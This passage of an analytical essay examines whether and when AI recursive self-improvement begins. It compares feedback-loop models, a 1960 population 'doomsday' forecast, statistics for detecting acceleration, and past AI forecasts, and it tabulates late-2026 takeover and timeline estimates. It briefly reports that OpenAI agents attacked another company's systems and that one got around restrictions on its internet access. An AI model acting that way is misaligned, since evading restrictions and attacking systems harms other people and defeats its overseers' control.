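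Davidson's toy model gives a similar answer to Cotra's, provided there is a software-only singularity, meaning that software progress keeps accelerating with no increase in computing power. This requires r to be greater than 1 in the equation above. Lifland and colleagues report that the model then predicts superintelligence in about a year. The forecasters infer that SAR would come sometime in 2027 in that case.

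The difficult part is judging whether the condition holds. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: a higher capability score gives more research labour, more labour gives more total research effort, and more effort gives a higher score. He thinks METR's report shows that the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because research labour rose so much during about two years' worth of progress on the index. He raised his estimate of the second step only slightly, since compute may still become a bottleneck. He raised his estimate of the third a bit, because some recent progress was easier than people expected.

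This division makes METR's finding harder to dismiss, because a sceptic who doubts that AI caused the speed-up still has to explain it. Unless hiring or experiment compute rose sharply, research must have become more productive than anyone thought, which would strengthen the third step. But Davidson thinks the evidence "could still go either way" and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures forecasters. His one-year figure therefore describes what happens in one of two cases.

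### Calculations that find the loop too weak

Cunningham and colleagues tested the loop directly. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

returns to research × growth in research effort per index point × index points per unit of software growth.

They set the first number at 1. The third is about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

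To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies showed no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is 9% per point over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the true value should be lower, because the fourfold figure is very likely too high and labour is only part of research effort. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

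That conclusion is sensitive to r, the returns to research. If r were 2, as the highest estimate of software progress implies, the threshold would fall to just under 8%, and 9% would be enough. Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The autumn figures don't clearly reverse the result. Anthropic's staff reported a 1.25-fold coding speed-up around September 2025 and a roughly 12-fold general productivity gain in October 2026. If the company's index rose by 26 points a year and its points are comparable to the ECI's, productivity grew by about 8% per point. A similar calculation for February to September 2025 gives about 3%. On these numbers the loop has become stronger, but it remains below 15% even before discounting for exaggeration or for the part of research that isn't labour.

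Naam's estimate in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) is more pessimistic. He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, which gives a shortfall of this size under fairly ordinary assumptions. If AI had doubled researchers' productivity over the 16 points, instead of quadrupling it, the gain would be 4.4% per point. If only half of that gain reached total research effort, effort would rise by 2.2% per point, about a seventh of the threshold.

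Naam also argued that diminishing returns make each step take exponentially more resources, and that there was no evidence yet of progress accelerating. METR's assessment has since weakened the second argument, at least for Anthropic. In his November follow-up, Naam instead relies on how slowly AI's success at real tasks inside OpenAI has grown. The first argument is still a serious objection, because no forecast of a 2027 takeover is based on a measurement of how fast improvements will get harder to find once AI is looking for them.

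### Assumptions that separate the two sides

The two groups disagree partly because they ask different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate if companies added no people and no chips, while Lifland and colleagues ask when SAR will arrive if companies keep adding both. If SAR were 40 index points away, reaching it would take about three years at Anthropic's old rate and 18 months at its present one, without any further acceleration. SAR could therefore arrive in 2028 even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining. According to Davidson's first version, fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion.

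The remaining disagreements concern the following assumptions:

- **Index points and real research.** The research-taste method needs recent gains on Anthropic's index to reflect equally fast gains in judgement. Naam's data from OpenAI suggest that ordinary work improves more slowly than scores do.
- **The value of the next point.** Lifland and colleagues expect each point to raise productivity by more than the last. Naam expects diminishing returns. The rise from 3% to 8% per point favours the forecasters so far, but it depends on staff judging their own productivity.
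- **Replacing experiments with thought.** A fast takeoff after SAR requires AI researchers to learn much more from each experiment, or to manage with cheaper ones.
- **The last human tasks.** Early dates assume that research taste will improve along with coding. If it doesn't, faster coding will bring less and less.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI has suddenly become so good at. In both, he says, applying known techniques with enormous persistence can uncover many easy gains that people missed. The comparison is good for work that a computer can check with little computation, such as speeding up a training program, but weaker for choosing a new network design.

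Companies could measure some of what is missing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. More simply, companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost as much as doubling both, the main argument against a fast takeoff would be much weaker.

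## Why the transition is hard to date, before and after it happens

Experiments like these would settle some of the disagreement, but even a company that ran them could not name a date with confidence. Early data fit several curves that lead to very different futures, and the scores are noisy. Evidence of a change also arrives months after it happens. By then people may have acted on a forecast and altered what happens next.

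### A population forecast for 13 November 2026

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois once produced a forecast that fitted nearly 2,000 years of data and still failed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

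N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the population goes to infinity. The paper's title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. Interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke and points out that the calculation had an error of five and a half years either way.

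The curve typically missed the estimates by only about 7%, and it had a plausible mechanism. Most population models assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people, unlike flies, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at keeping itself alive. In their fit, the growth rate was nearly proportional to the population. The feedback equation for runaway software progress has the same form, with software efficiency in place of population.

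On such a curve, each doubling takes about half the time left. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

Predictions of the date also seemed to be getting more accurate. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They estimated their own error at about 10 years, and noted that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond the period their data covered.

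For three decades the formula held up well. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate than many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s. A bibliography kept by Stuart Umpleby lists a 1975 item in *Science* on whether doomsday was on target, and one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

| Year | Population by the formula (mid-year) | Actual population |
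|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion |
| 2011 | 12 billion | 7 billion |
| 2022 | 42 billion | 8 billion |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula started to become less accurate around 1993. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. But the growth rate had already peaked in 1963, at about 2.3% a year, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Between 1974 and 1987 it averaged 1.7%, while the formula required 1.9% at the start of that period and 2.5% at the end. The population had grown faster than the formula predicted during the 1960s, and this surplus hid the slowdown for nearly 20 years.

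On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people, and their number was growing by less than 1% a year. People had chosen to have fewer children, which no one could have predicted from the earlier totals. Anyone who followed the growth rate instead of the total would have had much earlier warning that the curve no longer fit.

### Curves that agree so far

Forecasters of RSI have a far shorter record. In this invented example, each curve starts at a company's old pace of progress and reaches twice that pace after 12 months.

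| Curve | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve that levels off at 3 times the old pace | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Hyperbola, like the population curve | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | Infinite |

Over the first year, the curves never differ by much more than 0.2. METR's range for Anthropic's present speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3, so nobody could distinguish the curves with measurements that imprecise. By 18 months, the hyperbola is clearly separate from the S-curve and the exponential, which are still close enough to confuse. But by then, three quarters of the time before the hyperbola becomes infinite has passed.

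A theory of the mechanism can help to choose between the curves, but von Foerster and colleagues had a theory too, so the theory must be tested separately. For RSI, this means checking whether each gain in AI capability adds as much to research as the last one did, as a demographer would check birth rates and not only the total population.

### How long it takes to detect a faster pace

Noise would make a change of pace hard to see even if everyone agreed on the curve. Suppose a company finishes one model a month, and each model's score typically lands 2 index points above or below the underlying trend. A forecaster fits a straight line through the latest *n* scores. The standard error of its slope, in points per year, is

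12 × 2 × √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1))).

For six models, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 210, and the standard error is 5.7 points a year. Scientists often take a difference seriously only when it is at least about two standard errors. The table compares an old pace of 15 points a year with two faster ones.

| Months of data | Standard error (points a year) | Rise from 15 to 30, in standard errors | Rise from 15 to 20, in standard errors |
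|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Six months is therefore usually enough to detect a doubling in the pace of progress, while a rise of one third takes about a year. After six months, a doubling would pass the two-standard-error test about three times in four, and a rise to 20 only about one time in eight. An unchanged pace would pass about 2% of the time, so someone who ran a fresh test every six months for five years would have about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm.

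The calculation assumes that the old pace is known exactly, that the new pace began all at once at the start of the period, and that the models' errors are independent. Real data are less favorable than this. With a new model every two months, a rise from 15 to 20 would take about 14 months to detect. Models that a company builds on the same base also share strengths and weaknesses, so six of them may provide much less information than six models built separately.

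This calculation lets the fitted line start at any height. If the forecaster requires it to start where the old trend ended, the standard error after six months falls to 2.5 points a year, and a rise from 15 to 20 points a year becomes just detectable. But a single jump can then look like faster progress. If a company made one jump of 5.8 points, like the one at Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at 15 points a year, the restricted line would show about 31 points a year, roughly double the actual pace before and after the jump.

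OpenAI's data illustrate the harder case. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. The two companies may really differ, but a few months of scores can neither establish nor rule out such a small increase.

### Recognition lag

Recessions are also hard to date. The American recession that began in December 2007 ended in June 2009, but the committee that dates business cycles for the National Bureau of Economic Research did not announce the end until September 2010. The committee had a settled concept of a recession, public monthly statistics and decades of practice, but it still took 15 months. It waits until it no longer has serious doubts, because government agencies revise their early figures and a short recovery can turn back into a decline.

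RSI has no settled definition, and no public monthly statistics track it. Even with extensive private data, METR needed 16 weeks to conclude that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had begun arranging the assessment earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat.

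Outsiders wait longer than insiders for evidence, because a company may use a new model for months before releasing it. Mowshowitz notes that only the unreleased models showed that Anthropic's faster pace was more than a single jump at Mythos. If companies begin to hold back their best models for longer, because the models are dangerous or more valuable inside the company, public scores could rise more slowly just as internal scores rise faster.

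Redaction adds a further delay. Until the missing evidence appears in released models, a second company's data or another audit, outsiders must trust METR's judgement, so they have to consider the evaluators as well as the evidence. Mother Jones notes that a co-author of the METR report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR has since changed its rules to make staff in that position withdraw.

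A fixed lag also hides more progress as the pace rises. At their old rate of 13.6 index points a year, Anthropic's models gained about 4.5 points in four months. They now gain nearly 9 in that time, and would gain about 17 if the pace doubled again. During a 15-month delay like the recession committee's, they would gain more than 30 points at the present rate, about as much as they used to gain in two and a half years.

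The change can be hard to date even when it clearly happened. If the example above also included 19 monthly scores from before the change, a forecaster with six months of later scores could date a jump in pace from 15 to 30 to within about three months either way. For a rise from 15 to 20, the margin would still be about seven months after a full year of later scores. Even historians with all of a company's internal records may therefore know the year AI took over its research but disagree about the season.

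### Forecasts that change the outcome

Von Foerster and colleagues said in their subtitle that the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" in the past two millennia, a condition that most retellings drop. They also wanted people to make the forecast fail, and proposed cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The global birth rate is now slightly below half of what it was in 1960. The paper probably did little to cause that decline, but a warning that more people heeded could have had the same result, and the forecast would have looked equally wrong.

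Forecasts of RSI may well have such effects, because the few companies involved read them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano therefore calls for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. If he gets the pause, his forecast will probably fail, but that would not show his reasoning was bad.

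Companies did pause in 2026, though mostly because of how their models had behaved. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. In September it paused training of its most capable models when an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Short pauses like these have little direct effect on progress. At 26 index points a year, a two-week pause loses one point, which is less than the scatter of a single score in the example above, while a year's pause would lose 26.

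A forecast can also bring the event closer. Investors who believe that AI will soon do its own research have a reason to pay for more chips now, and a government that fears losing a race has a reason to remove obstacles. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for the industry to slow down in the same months that METR was measuring a doubled pace at his company.

The usual remedy is a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each course that companies and governments might take.

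| What companies and governments do | Chance that they do it | Chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2028 if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on much as now | 65% | 60% |
| Pause for a long time | 25% | 30% |
| Invest much faster | 10% | 70% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives an overall chance of about 54%. If the forecast alarms people enough to raise the chance of a long pause to 50% and lower the chance of carrying on to 40%, the overall figure drops to 46%, although nobody has learned anything new about the technology. Two forecasters with the same view of AI can differ by that much because only one expects politicians to act.

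Mowshowitz makes a conditional forecast when he writes that it would surprise him, but not shock him, if nobody slowed AI down and nothing close to SAR had appeared by the end of 2028. The condition protects him from being marked wrong because of a pause. Such a condition could also protect a bad forecaster indefinitely, since something about the world always changes. Von Foerster's conditional forecast was true but of little use, because he and his colleagues gave no odds that growth would continue as before. A conditional forecast is useful only if the forecaster lists the conditions in advance, says how likely each one is, and agrees to be judged on the one that occurs.

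### Whether there is a moment to date

Mowshowitz thinks it is still useful to speak of a point at which RSI has clearly begun in earnest, even though that point has no exact time. By then, people are increasingly out of the loop and progress is accelerating. He adds that observers should expect the acceleration to continue through progress that would previously have taken many years.

That last condition concerns the future, so nobody can confirm it at the time. A lasting acceleration looks the same in its first month as a burst of progress that fades after six months. The recession committee has the same difficulty with recoveries, so it waits and then chooses a month by convention.

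Two dates would describe the start of RSI more honestly than one. The first is when a well-informed observer should have seen a real chance, perhaps 10%, that AI had begun to take over research. The second is when the same observer could no longer reasonably doubt it, with a probability of, say, 95%. Decisions matter most in the months between them. The disagreement between Anthropic and Cotra suggests that the company is between two such dates for its own, much lower threshold of doubled progress.

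### Warning signs and the cost of waiting

Some signs should appear before anyone can be certain, although each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it could come early | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| The growth rate of scores rises, with unreleased models included | Growth rates turn before totals look unusual, as they did for world population | A one-time jump, or models tuned to the tests |
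| AI finishes a growing share of research tasks without correction | It has to manage single tasks before it can manage whole projects | Staff who have learned to delegate the easy ones |
| Researchers more often prefer AI's choice of the next experiment to their own | Choosing experiments is among the last large jobs that people do | A comparison that uses only moments when the person chose badly |
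| The time between one internal model and a clearly better one shrinks | A strengthening feedback loop shortens each generation | A sudden increase in computing power |

These signs are most useful if the company decides beforehand what would count as an alarm, such as two of the signs appearing in two successive quarters. Otherwise people will argue about the wording of each new figure, as they did when Anthropic described a speed-up of nearly 2 as "not yet" 2. A company could publish the first and last signs as rounded figures without telling rivals much about how it achieved them.

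How strong the evidence must be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the transition is under way, *C* the cost of a pause and *H* the harm that the pause would prevent. Pausing is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

If the harm would be 20 times as large as the loss from pausing, a 5% chance of that harm is enough to justify a pause. But if the pause would prevent only a quarter of the harm, because rival companies carry on or nobody uses the time well, the chance has to be 20%. Much of the argument about pausing is about how much of the harm a pause would prevent, and better measurements of AI progress would not settle that.

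False alarms also do harm beyond the pauses they cause. Someone who acts whenever the chance reaches 5% will be wrong about 19 times in 20, and after a few needless pauses people will stop listening. Some measures are also hard to reverse. In 1960 the proposals for dealing with population growth included legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Many countries now worry about low birth rates, and a law based on the curve might well have stayed in force after population growth stopped following it.

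In the example of monthly models, another six months of data cut the standard error from 5.7 points a year to 2.0. But if the pace has doubled, the company's models will have advanced as far in those six months as they used to in a year. Critics of the 2027 dates can reasonably ask for better evidence than a heavily redacted report, but if those dates are right, most of that evidence will arrive too late to be useful.

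Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it collapses when nothing decisive happens that year. This favours steps that do little harm if the alarm is false. A company loses far less by giving evaluators permanent access to internal scores, or by rehearsing how to stop a training run, than by stopping one. By the same inequality, it should take such steps at a much lower probability, and it can take them before it knows which curve it is on.

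## The record of past forecasts and how to combine the evidence into one

Deciding when to act requires estimating a probability. Since the 1960s, people have been predicting when machine intelligence will arrive. In his 1965 paper, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range with about four years left.

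Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions for *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third of the forecasters predicted AI in 15 to 25 years. That is suspicious, because forecasters in different decades should not all have expected AI in about 20 years. But right-censoring affects this record too. Someone who said "20 years" in 2010 can't be proved wrong until 2030. By 2012, only the predictions with the earliest dates could be counted as failures, so a list of failures makes forecasters as a group look more impatient than they were.

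### Errors in both directions

Forecasts for a year or two ahead are easier to check. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict how AI would stand a year later, and 421 took part. The table shows their median forecasts and the results, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
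| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

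The forecasters were too optimistic about one benchmark, too pessimistic about two and nearly right about the others. They were worse at predicting effects on the world. Revenue was almost twice what they forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they forecast. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so even people who expect advanced AI soon can underestimate it. A forecaster who scored their own entries on the blog Planned Obsolescence had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

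People who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well on the survey as people who expected them later, so we can't use skill at predicting next year's scores to decide whose date for full recursive self-improvement (RSI) to trust. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores mean.

Expert panels have more often been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

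Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* is one of the better long-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it for getting nearly everything right and lists the misses. Kokotajlo predicted two events too late. He expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also overestimated how fast AI-generated propaganda would spread, expecting a rise that did not happen.

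### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, gives numbers for many of its events, so people can check it before its final year. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters compare each measure's actual change with the change in the scenario. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

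Other measures did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion, though its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast. The time horizon could count as a success or a failure, depending on which forecast it is compared with. It was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.

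The overall grade also depends on how the forecasters average the measures. The 15 predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them concerned computing power, so the forecasters averaged within each category first, which gave 58% to 66%. They settled on roughly 65%.

A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the world. By the forecasters' own estimate, the gain in research productivity was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. One forecaster replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figure. The critic's point matters for dating RSI because research productivity drives everything after it in the scenario.

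In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They called their forecast of public concern about AI their biggest error, and they had also been wrong to expect China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026. In November, they worked out from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which they say is five months ahead of the scenario. The forecast of AI's effect on research had changed the most, going from the scenario's worst failure to one of its successes within a year, although the early figure came from thin data and the later one from a report that outsiders can't fully check.

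Newspapers have often misread the scenario's date, which was a forecast of the single most likely year, or mode. Forecasts are usually summarized by the median, the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance. If someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the rest over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030. A detailed scenario is also less likely to come true than its date alone. Lifland, interviewed in AXRP's *50* (2026), gives perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would end up with the particular kind of goals they have in the scenario.

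### How two forecasters changed their dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have unusually good records of what they used to believe. The table gives their median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which they now define as TED-AI. Most of it comes from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 row subtracts a year and a half, which is how far AI Futures Project says both medians had moved.

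| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

They had reasons for each change. Lifland revised his forecast in 2022 after AI progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated". During 2025 he moved his forecast later after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. In early 2026, both men moved their forecasts earlier again in response to METR's new measurements and Claude Opus 4.6.

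For the Automated Coder (AC), their August 2026 forecasts also came with ranges.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's median was about two years later than Kokotajlo's, but his upper limit was 40 years later. He allowed for unknown mistakes in the model, as he had in 2025, when the model's December 2028 date for a similar milestone seemed too early to him. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

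In August, Kokotajlo, who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) soonest, gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. By the November update, all the forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They now gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

### What large revisions show

Mowshowitz thinks the November updates went in the right direction but came far too late. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months, so a report that confirmed it should not have changed anyone's mind so much. He also fears that some people are now overreacting.

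Forecasters should revise their probabilities in response to news, but other people shouldn't be able to predict the revisions. If Lifland had known in 2022 that he would probably move to an earlier date again in 2024, he should have moved at once. The table shows five moves in a row towards earlier dates between 2021 and April 2025, if his mid-2024 median of 2035 is included. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only about 6% of the time. Lifland says that in 2021 he was discounting early dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them, which partly explains his starting point.

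The size of revisions can also be tested. A well-calibrated forecaster's probability today equals the average of what it will be tomorrow, so her successive changes are uncorrelated. If she begins at *p* and follows the question until it resolves at 0 or 1, her squared changes should on average add up to

*p* × (1 − *p*).

If a forecast starts at 30%, its squared changes should add up to 0.21 on average by the time the question is resolved. A forecast that moves to 40%, then 60%, then 100% when the event happens has exactly that total (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16). One that moves from 30% to 60%, back to 30%, up to 60% again and then to 100% has a total of 0.43. That much movement on one question may be bad luck, but the same excess across many questions would mean that the forecaster overreacts to news.

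Medians given as calendar years need more care, because they move later as time passes without the event. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and just under five years away in January 2026. Someone who thought AGI had the same chance of arriving every year would have moved the date by about three years over that period without learning anything new. Kokotajlo's median instead stayed at 2027 for two years and then moved by more than three years within about twelve months, but reports that he had "delayed" the event treated the whole change as an admission of error.

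The surprise of November 2026 differs from the other evidence because it tests a model. With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Model gave the acceleration a chance of under 4%, before he added his own judgement. The result should reduce trust in the model, although a forecaster who makes many predictions will sometimes see a 4% event. Suppose someone had 80% confidence in that model and 20% in a rival that gave the same acceleration a 20% chance. The acceleration is five times as likely under the rival, so confidence in the original falls to 44%.

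The observation is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of it, the part due to AI was between about 1.2 and 2.4. If the true value was near the lower end, the August forecast was reasonable, and a forecaster who treats 1.7 as a fact will revise their forecast too much.

### Scoring a forecast before its event

Once an event has happened or its deadline has passed, the Brier score is the usual way to grade a probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion leading to AI more competent than any human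 expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure is 55%, they will score as follows:

| Outcome by 2029 | Kokotajlo's Brier score | Erdil's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Even that result will be only weak evidence of who understood AI better. Someone who now trusts the two men equally should favor Kokotajlo 73% to 27% if the explosion happens, and Erdil 64% to 36% if it doesn't. Both agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either was high enough to make a serious plan necessary.

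A forecast can be scored before its deadline only if it comes with intermediate predictions. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author credits Anthropic for making a prediction but wishes it had been more precise and had included predictions for the period before powerful AI arrives. Without them, the company could keep its forecast until the last month and nobody could show that it was off course. The author described what that period would have to look like if the prediction were true, and thought the prediction was unlikely to come true.

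Vague wording also makes sceptics' forecasts hard to score. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of that year. If Anthropic's pace has doubled but people still direct the research, readers will disagree about whether the forecast was right. A threshold for acceleration or a test such as SAR would narrow that disagreement.

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI software research would be running at 1.9 times its normal speed and the leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. In a typical run of the project's 2025 forecasting model, the 80% time horizon, meaning the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, reached about three working weeks by the same date. Such forecasts are most useful when one can be wrong while the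 others are right. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached one working week at the easier 50% level, so the time horizon will probably fall short of the forecast even though AI's effect on research is ahead of it.

A forecaster should also say beforehand how much each marker matters. Otherwise it is easy to remember the successful ones as important and the failures as details. Ranges provide another check. If someone gives 80% ranges for 20 quantities, about 16 results should fall inside them. Nineteen or twenty would suggest the ranges were too wide, and ten would suggest they were far too narrow.

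Good forecasters also publish the size of their errors. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author had expected time horizons on cheaply checkable software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, and now puts them at around 20 times. The author also estimates that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are only 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's tests. Naam estimates that they are 33 times shorter at OpenAI, though he uses 80% success and estimates the benchmark horizon from an index. The next detailed data from a company could show that one of these estimates is wrong, long before anyone builds a SAR.

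### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Several people changed or published their forecasts after METR's report. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) records Christiano's estimate of about a one in three chance that superintelligence will exist within a year if developers do not slow down. The headline of *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) uses a different figure of his, for the risk of AI taking control from people. He thinks that risk is significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. In a series of public lectures, he put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, without giving a date (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano, 2026). Because these forecasts cover different outcomes, periods and conditions, the differences between them do not show that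 he changed his mind.

Others had given dates earlier in the year. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark put the chance of an AI successor being built with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. He has since moved his date for full RSI to 2027. *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years*, by the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a September paper in which more than 20 researchers made some tentative extrapolations. The Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's dates in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The website Metaculus pools forecasts from anyone who signs up.

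| Forecaster | Date made (2026) | Event | Probability or date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | SAR in 2027 | Likely | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | TED-AI before 2028 | 35% to 65% | As above |
| Christiano | 16 November | Superintelligence within a year | About 1/3 | No slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November | SAR in 2027 | Under 50%, "but not so far under" | None stated |
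| Kokotajlo | 27 November | Full automation of AI research in 2027 | Slightly over 50% | None stated |
| Erdil | 27 November | Self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, within three years | 10% to 20% | None stated |
| Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Clark | May | Successor built with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
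| OpenAI | September | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, with no probability |
| Paper by more than 20 researchers | September | Automation of research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue |
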